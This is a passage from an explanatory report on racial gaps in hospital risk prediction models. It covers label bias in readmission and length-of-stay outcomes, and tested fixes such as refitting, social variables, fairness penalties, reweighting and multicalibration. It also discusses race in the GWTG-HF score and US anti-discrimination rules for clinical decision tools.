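Settling this would require data from outside the audit. Researchers could link discharge records to death certificates, emergency visits and hospital stays in neighbouring states. They could also contact a random sample of patients 30 days after discharge, ask whether they had needed care and what had stopped them from getting it, and measure their blood pressure, weight and oxygen levels. The important comparison is between Black and White patients who had the same score and were not readmitted. If Wang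 and colleagues are right, the Black patients should be in worse health, with more deaths at home and more needed care missed. If teaching hospitals prevented the readmissions, the Black patients should be no worse off, and the extra false positives should be concentrated in those hospitals.

Obermeyer and colleagues showed that this kind of test is practical by comparing laboratory results and blood pressure in Black and White patients with the same cost-based score. Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their diabetes was more severe. Neither measurement depends on spending on care, although both require the patient to have seen a doctor.

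### Waits to leave hospital, and early deaths

The length of a stay includes any days when the patient is well enough to leave but is waiting for a place in a nursing home, for an insurer to approve that place, or for someone to take them home. A label of "seven days or more" applies equally to a patient who was ill for a week and one who recovered in three days and waited for four.

Whether that matters depends on the model's purpose. A hospital planning its beds needs to know how long each bed will be in use, for whatever reason, so the recorded stay is the right label. It is a poor label for a model meant to identify the most seriously ill patients, or those whose discharge a case manager could speed up.

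Studies disagree about whether Black or White patients are more likely to need a place in a nursing facility or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. *Racial and socioeconomic disparities in postoperative outcomes following coronary artery bypass grafting* (2025) found that 16.1% of Black patients and 11.0% of White patients who survived heart bypass surgery went to one. Song and colleagues found a lower share among Black patients (21.9%) than White patients (24.1%) across all Medicare stays before the pandemic. Age may explain the difference, since the White Medicare patients were much older.

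None of these figures measures how long patients waited to leave. In Maryland, Black patients stayed an average of 5.2 days and White patients 4.7, but slightly more of the Black patients went home without further services (78% against 76%). If waiting for a place elsewhere fully explained the longer stays, the other 22% of Black patients would have had to wait an average of at least two days longer than the equivalent White patients. Such a large average difference seems unlikely, so illness or other delays probably contributed. Insurance may be one source of delay. Medicaid covered 31% of Black patients' stays in Maryland and 14% of White patients', so slow Medicaid approvals would affect Black patients more. Hospitals could measure these delays by recording the date each patient was medically ready to leave. A developer could then train one model on the days of treatment and another on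 the days of waiting.

Early deaths also distort the length-of-stay label, because a patient who dies on the second day has a short stay, just like one who recovers quickly. In the brain injury study, doctors who withdrew treatment typically did so on the second day, and the median hospital stay was six days for White patients, seven for Black patients and nine for Hispanic patients. Suppose every patient whose treatment was withdrawn died within a week and 60% of the others stayed longer than a week. Then 41% of White patients and 51% of Black patients would have long stays on record, even if the survivors in both groups recovered at the same speed.

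Among ordinary inpatients, early deaths are too rare to have much effect on long-stay rates. At Stanford, Black and White patients died in hospital equally often, so early deaths cannot explain why a larger share of Black patients stayed a week or longer.

### Why an audit with the same label misses the problem

Audits usually test a model against the same kind of outcome it was trained to predict. If that outcome is biased, the test has the same bias as the model. In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need hospital care within 30 days of discharge. Of those 200, 180 return in group F, but only 120 return in group G, where transport is poor.

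| | Group F | Group G |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who need care | 20% | 20% |
| Patients readmitted | 18% | 12% |
| Predicted risk, model without group membership | 15% | 15% |
| Observed ÷ predicted readmissions | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Predicted risk, model with group membership | 18% | 12% |
| Observed ÷ predicted readmissions | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The model without group membership gives equal scores to groups with equal need, but an auditor who compares its predictions with readmissions would conclude that it overstates the risk in group G. Adding group membership calibrates the model perfectly. If the hospital then offers support to everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, it will offer support to everyone in group F and nobody in group G.

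Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, give a general account of this problem. They call the recorded outcome a proxy for the true outcome of interest, Y. Let s be the best possible prediction of the proxy, given a patient's recorded characteristics and group. The proxy is biased if patients with the same s have different average values of Y in the two groups:

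E[Y | s, group 1] ≠ E[Y | s, group 2]

In the example, the proxy is biased because something other than need affects who returns. Mhasawade and colleagues represent such situations as diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, such as from need for care to readmission. If group membership is connected to readmission only through need, people with the same need return equally often in both groups, and the proxy is unbiased in this causal sense. Poor transport in group G creates a second connection that bypasses need. A proxy can also come before the true outcome, as when researchers use a complication in hospital to stand in for later disability. It is then biased if people with the same complication later have different rates of disability in the two groups, for instance because one group gets less rehabilitation.

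The researchers tested this reasoning with simulated data in which the true outcome was known. They trained a model on a biased proxy and compared its calibration between groups. The model passed when they tested it on that proxy but failed when they tested it on the true outcome. It also failed on two unbiased proxies, though the failure was harder to see on the one with more random error. A gap on an unbiased proxy is therefore evidence of a gap in the true outcome, but finding no gap is weaker evidence that none exists, because random error can hide one.

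They then repeated part of the cost study, using synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. A model that predicted costs without using race gave Black patients the same scores as White patients who had fewer chronic illnesses. Adding race made its cost predictions about equally accurate for both groups around the score at which the programme considered patients for enrolment. But it widened the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, because the model had learned that Black patients cost less. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025), in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, prove that forcing a model to be equally calibrated across groups on biased labels necessarily makes it miscalibrated on the true labels.

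To find label bias in this way, an auditor needs at least one other, unbiased outcome and must know enough about how the data arose to defend that choice. Mhasawade and colleagues treat the number of chronic illnesses as unbiased. That is debatable, since only diagnosed illnesses are counted. If doctors miss more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in health at a given score is larger than the one in these studies.

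A suitable second outcome is easiest to find for models that predict death, because public records show whether and when someone died, wherever it happened. Finding one for readmission models is harder, because no database records every patient who needed a hospital bed and did not get one.

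## What happens to the gaps when a model is changed?

No change that researchers have tested reliably closes the gaps, and some make predictions worse for nearly every group. In Maryland, refitting a readmission formula to local patients halved its gap in missed readmissions, but mainly because the new version ranked all patients' risk more accurately. Adding neighbourhood data has usually made little difference. Forcing a model to treat groups alike tends to reduce its accuracy. Correcting the model's probabilities separately for each group looks more promising, although the best test of this approach involved predicting emergency admissions, not deaths or readmissions.

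Each change also tests a possible cause. Refitting a model should narrow a gap that arises because developers fitted it to patients elsewhere, and adding information about patients' lives at home should narrow one that arises because the records lack it. The studies used past records, so they can show whether predictions improved but not whether patients were better off.

### Refitting a formula to local patients

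Wang and colleagues refitted the CMS readmission formula on a random half of each state's medical discharges and tested it on the other half. The gap in false negative rates between White and Black patients fell from 10 percentage points to 5 in Maryland and from 18 to 13 in Florida. The gap in false positive rates fell from 11 points to 4 in Maryland and from 13 to 8 in Florida. The researchers conclude that refitting the formula on local data reduced bias and improved predictions.

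Better ranking narrows such gaps by itself, however, because fewer patients are then close to the cut-off. The bell-curve calculation used earlier for LACE and HOSPITAL can estimate the size of this effect, on the further assumption that the odds of readmission differ between Black and White medical patients by as much as they do among all patients:

| State and weights | AUROC, White | FNR, White | FNR, Black: expected | FNR, Black: actual |
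|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, published | 0.65 | 34% | 24% | 24% |
| Maryland, refitted | 0.74 | 31% | 25% | 26% |
| Florida, published | 0.63 | 47% | 28% | 28% |
| Florida, refitted | 0.68 | 41% | 28% | 28% |

The expected figures almost exactly match the actual ones, so better ranking can account for nearly all of the narrowing. The calculation is less accurate for false positives in Florida, where it predicts higher rates for Black patients than the formula produced. In Maryland, the refitted formula's main effect for Black patients was fewer false positives, and it missed slightly more of their readmissions than the published formula did.

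Refitting also widened the gap between the average predicted risks of Black and White patients. With the published weights, the gap was about half a percentage point in Maryland and 0.7 points in Florida. With the new weights, it was 1.7 and 3.0 points, much closer to the actual differences of 1.6 and 3.2 points among all patients. The formula's error rates for the two groups nevertheless became more similar.

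Not every hospital could refit a model this way. Wang and colleagues had about 357,000 discharges to work with in Maryland alone. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, a 2026 study that includes two satellite hospitals in mostly rural parts of Tennessee, reports that smaller hospitals have trouble updating models with their own data, though techniques that enlarge a small dataset can help.

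### Adding information about patients' circumstances

Black patients tend to return to hospital more often than White patients with the same readmission score. One possible reason is that the scores leave out poverty, housing and transport, but most attempts to add such information have changed little.

*Effects of neighborhood-level data on performance and algorithmic equity of a model* (2021) compared two regression models on 1,316 Philadelphia residents whom the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals had treated for heart failure. The first used clinical and demographic variables, and the second added the area deprivation index, a measure of neighbourhood poverty. The first model had a Brier score of 0.12 for White patients and 0.13 for non-White patients. Adding the index did not significantly change overall performance or the difference between the groups.

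The study was small, and the Brier score is a poor test of calibration, as explained earlier. The index could have corrected a modest underestimate of non-White patients' risk without changing the score much.

In a larger study, *Evaluating the Impact of Social Determinants on Health Prediction*, Yang, Kwak and colleagues (2023) linked 42,665 intensive-care patients in the Boston database MIMIC-IV to public data on income, education, housing, transport and access to care. One of their three sources had 1,327 variables. They then predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and death within a year.

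The social variables alone predicted poorly, with an AUROC below 0.60 for every outcome, and adding them to the hospital data did not improve the AUROC. For readmission, a model using test results, diagnoses and severity scores had an AUROC of 0.67 with or without the social variables. The researchers repeated the readmission test on 13,324 patients in All of Us, a national research programme, and the AUROC was 0.60 either way.

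Some other measures did improve. Adding one set of social variables to all the hospital data cut the readmission model's average calibration error from 0.39 to 0.35 and its false positive rate from 35% to 27%. But only 6% of these patients were readmitted, so an error of 0.39 means the model was already predicting far too many readmissions. Lowering everyone's predicted risk would have reduced both the calibration error and the false positives. It would also have made the model miss more readmissions, and the model with the social variables did miss more.

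The results for Black patients with diabetes were no more encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested nine combinations of hospital and social data on each of the three outcomes, measuring calibration error, false positive rate and the share of cases found. Of these 81 comparisons, seven showed that performance got significantly better and seven that it got significantly worse.

These tests don't rule out an effect of social circumstances, because the researchers used figures for whole counties to protect patients' privacy. Boston lies within one county, so a patient from its richest neighbourhood and one from its poorest would have had nearly the same values. Yang and colleagues expect information about individuals to work better.

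So far, though, adding information about individual patients has also had modest results. *Effect of disability, homelessness, and neighborhood marginalization on risk adjustment*, a 2024 study, included patients' own disability and homelessness, but the AUROC stayed at 0.84 for death in hospital and 0.64 for readmission within seven days. *Build fair machine learning models to predict adverse outcomes*, published in 2026, added both individual and neighbourhood information to models of readmission or death within six months of treatment for heart failure, and the models' ability to rank patients changed only slightly.

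In one study of hospital deaths among people with heart failure, adding postcode-level data on income, education, poverty and unemployment improved predictions for Black patients but not for others, according to The Hospitalist. The neighbourhood data must have carried information about Black patients' risk beyond their race, because using postcode as a stand-in for race wouldn't improve how a model ranks Black patients against one another. This would be expected if the usual records leave out more of the relevant information about Black patients, which Chen and colleagues would call a difference in noise.

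### Penalising differences between groups

Developers can also make equal treatment part of a model's training. Pfohl and colleagues trained neural networks to minimise the sum

prediction error + λ × difference between groups

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and when it is zero the model is trained only for accuracy. The researchers defined the difference between groups in three ways, comparing predictions for all patients, for only those who had the outcome, or for patients with and without the outcome separately. For each definition, they compared either the average prediction or the whole distribution of predictions, which gave six penalties. They tried ten values of λ for each penalty, from 0.001 to 10, on 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race and ethnicity, sex or age).

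The penalties usually made predictions more alike across groups, as intended, but also less accurate within nearly every group. When the penalty compared patients with the same outcome, performance fell steadily in all groups as the penalty's weight (λ) rose, with few exceptions, and calibration generally worsened. Penalties that compared all patients, regardless of outcome, had more varied effects and sometimes did little harm.

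In the readmission model, the strongest penalty on the predictions for readmitted patients also removed nearly all of the difference in predictions between age groups as a whole, but the AUROC fell sharply for every age group. Another penalty, meant to give readmitted women and men similar predictions, left their predictions further apart than they were without it.

Groups A and B from the earlier example show why accuracy suffers. Their readmission rates were 14% and 20%, and the score was correct for both. A penalty strong enough to give both groups the same average prediction might set it at 17%, 3 percentage points too high for group A and 3 points too low for group B. Most of the Stanford models were also well calibrated before the researchers added a penalty, so the differences in predictions that the penalties removed probably reflected, in large part, real differences in risk.

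The main exception involved Black patients at Stanford, for whom the original readmission model had its lowest AUROC. A fairly strong penalty on the predictions for all patients raised that AUROC from 0.66 to 0.69. Because there were so few Black patients, the original model may have learned chance patterns in their records, and the penalty may have suppressed some of those patterns. But the test data included only about 45 readmitted Black patients, and the researchers tried many penalties, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

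Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may exaggerate the trade-off. Setting a firm limit on the difference between groups, instead of adding a penalty for it, might reduce accuracy less. They also argue that equal predictions are the wrong goal in themselves, because what matters is how the care that a prediction triggers affects patients.

### Giving some patients more weight

A developer who doesn't want to make any group's predictions worse can instead try to improve them for the group with the worst ones. Pfohl and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in their later study. They trained separate models for each group, trained a model on equal numbers of patients from every group, and chose between finished models by their performance in the worst-off group. They also tried distributionally robust optimisation, which repeatedly checks which group has the worst predictions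 and gives its patients more weight in the next round of training.

The study covered predictions of death, readmission and long stays at Stanford, and of deaths in intensive care in the MIMIC-III and eICU databases. With relatively few exceptions, no method did better for every group than ordinary training on all the patients together.

Before it was changed, the Stanford model of hospital death ranked patients by risk about equally well in both racial groups, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Black patients (95% interval 0.77 to 0.87) and 0.80 for White patients. Its calibration was worse for Black patients than for the population as a whole. Training it on equal numbers of patients from each group roughly halved its calibration error for Black patients, but this improvement only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons.

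These results suggest that the training method seldom causes a gap. Pfohl and colleagues conclude, much as Chen and colleagues did, that predictions for a group are more likely to improve with data on more of its patients or better information about them.

Allen, Mataraso and colleagues (2020), in *A Racially Unbiased, Machine Learning Approach to Prediction of Mortality*, report more success. They used 28,460 patients from MIMIC-III, 18% of them non-White, and weighted each one during training:

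weight = share of patients expected if race and death were unrelated ÷ actual share

For example, non-White patients who died made up 4.6% of the data. If White and non-White patients had died at the same rate, the figure would have been 5.9%, so each of these patients would count about 1.3 times. (The researchers calculated the weights separately for seven age groups, so the real weights were different.)

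Weighting reduced the gap in false negative rate between White and non-White patients from 2.3 percentage points to 1.6. Neither gap differed significantly from zero (p = 0.07 and 0.20), and the change amounts to about nine of the 1,322 non-White patients who died. Allen and colleagues call the weighted model unbiased, but the remaining gap has a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, which is too wide to establish that. Most of the authors worked for Dascena, the company behind the model.

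The paper describes its outcome as death in hospital, but the label may also include deaths after discharge. In the paper, 32% of patients died, two to three times the rate in other studies of MIMIC-III.

A more basic objection is that the weights hide real differences in risk. In these data, 25% of non-White patients and 34% of White patients died. Weighting makes the death rates look equal within each age group, so if non-White patients of a given age really do die less often, the model will overstate their risk. Intensive-care severity scores already overstate Black patients' risk. Allen and colleagues judged bias only by the false negative rate, which wouldn't reveal this problem.

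### Correcting probabilities for combined groups

If a model's probabilities are too high or too low for a group, a developer can correct them directly. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* tested a method called multicalibration on 160,016 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess and 22,222 to Boston Children's Hospital. The models predicted whether the hospital would admit the patient.

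Multicalibration starts with a finished model and sorts each group's patients into bands of predicted risk. Where the average prediction in a band differs from the actual admission rate by more than one percentage point, it adjusts the predictions. It then repeats the check, because a correction for women can disturb the predictions for Black patients, and stops when every large enough group passes. The researchers compared correcting for race and sex separately with correcting for combined groups, such as Black women or Hispanic men. This table gives the average calibration error across the combined groups:

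| Correction | Beth Israel Deaconess | Boston Children's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Race and sex separately | 0.074 (11% lower) | 0.086 (23% lower) |
| Combined groups | 0.065 (22% lower) | 0.080 (28% lower) |

At Beth Israel Deaconess, correcting for combined groups reduced the error by twice as much as correcting for race and sex separately. The advantage was smaller at the children's hospital. The AUROC stayed within 0.01 of its original value at both hospitals, whereas Pfohl and colleagues found losses. The two results are compatible because multicalibration moves predictions towards the actual rates, while the penalties pulled different groups' predictions towards each other.

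Some of the remaining error is probably noise. Beth Israel Deaconess had only 427 visits by Native American patients, and half of the data went to training, so the test would have included roughly 100 visits each by Native American men and women. Dividing so few visits among several risk bands produces a sizeable calibration error by chance, even when a model is correct.

The study also used a different algorithm to reduce missed admissions in the group with the highest false-negative rate (FNR). At Beth Israel Deaconess, the average FNR across combined groups fell from 14.2% to 13.2% when the researchers considered race and sex separately, and to 12.5% when they considered them together.

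Neither method has had a comparable test on hospital deaths or readmissions. Deaths are much rarer than emergency admissions, which made up 30% of visits at Beth Israel Deaconess, so a hospital would need far more patients to correct its predictions for the same groups. The hospital would also have to use each patient's race to calculate a score, which many clinicians and researchers oppose.

### Adding or removing race

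Among models of hospital death, the best-known example of that dispute is the Get With The Guidelines–Heart Failure score, the equation mentioned earlier that was built on 2005–2007 data. It uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, two blood tests, a history of chronic lung disease and race, and adds three points for patients who are not Black.

Doctors may use the score to decide who should see a cardiologist, so Black patients' lower scores could steer care away from them. Vyas and colleagues made this objection in a 2020 article on race in clinical formulas, which Allen and colleagues cite. The American Heart Association, whose programme produced the score, published it without giving a reason for the adjustment. Wang and colleagues similarly advise against using race in readmission models unless it is a biological or clinical risk factor for the outcome.

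However, recorded death rates do differ by race and ethnicity. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Outcomes and Treatment of Patients*, a national analysis of heart failure admissions, found that 3.09% of White patients, 2.23% of Hispanic patients and 1.83% of Black patients died in hospital. After adjustment for other characteristics, Black patients' odds of death were 26% lower than White patients' (95% interval 19% to 32%).

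Leaving race out therefore makes the probabilities less accurate. It overstates Black patients' risk and slightly understates White patients' risk, as in the earlier example of outcome shift.

The accuracy gained by adding race to a model may not be worth having if the recorded difference in deaths doesn't reflect how ill patients are. Black patients might die in hospital less often because doctors less often limit their treatment, or because hospitals admit them with milder heart failure when they have no regular doctor. A race term captures all such causes without distinguishing them, and it will be wrong wherever they differ from those in the original data.

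The effect of changing a model also depends on how hospitals use the score. Removing race from the formula would make Black patients more likely to see a cardiologist, but it would lower their priority if a hospital used the score to ration ventilators.

In September 2020 the American Heart Association (2020) told a congressional committee chairman that it had convened experts to revise the score. It said researchers had found that variables such as postcode and income define risk better than race does. The evidence on social variables only partly supports this. The original score is still on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators that many doctors use, but race is now optional. MDCalc's *GWTG-Heart Failure Risk Score* warns that race may or may not improve the estimate.

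### Checks by hospitals and the federal rules

Many hospitals don't know whether their own models have gaps. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, but only 44% had checked for bias. That is fewer than three in ten of all hospitals, though the share may have risen since.

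Federal law gives hospitals a reason to check. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, sex, age and other characteristics in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". These include paper triage flowcharts as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The rule would therefore cover a ventilator plan based on SOFA.

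Since May 2025, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or certain other characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This duty fits the audits' findings poorly because it covers the heart failure score but not SOFA, LACE or HOSPITAL, which use none of those characteristics but can still give inaccurate risk estimates for one group. A hospital might also respond by removing race from a formula, which could make its probabilities less accurate.

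In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions of the 2024 rule that had extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity (LeadingAge, *HHS no longer enforcing prohibition against gender identity discrimination*). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced in June 2026 that the rule's other provisions remained in force, so the requirements on race in decision support tools survived the ruling.

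HHS has since narrowed protection under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new rule under which HHS no longer uses disparate impact, meaning a policy's unequal effects on different groups, to determine whether discrimination has occurred. Section 1557 takes its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change may also weaken enforcement of the requirements on decision support tools. It would matter most for scores that leave out race, since complaints about them would usually have to rest on their effects.
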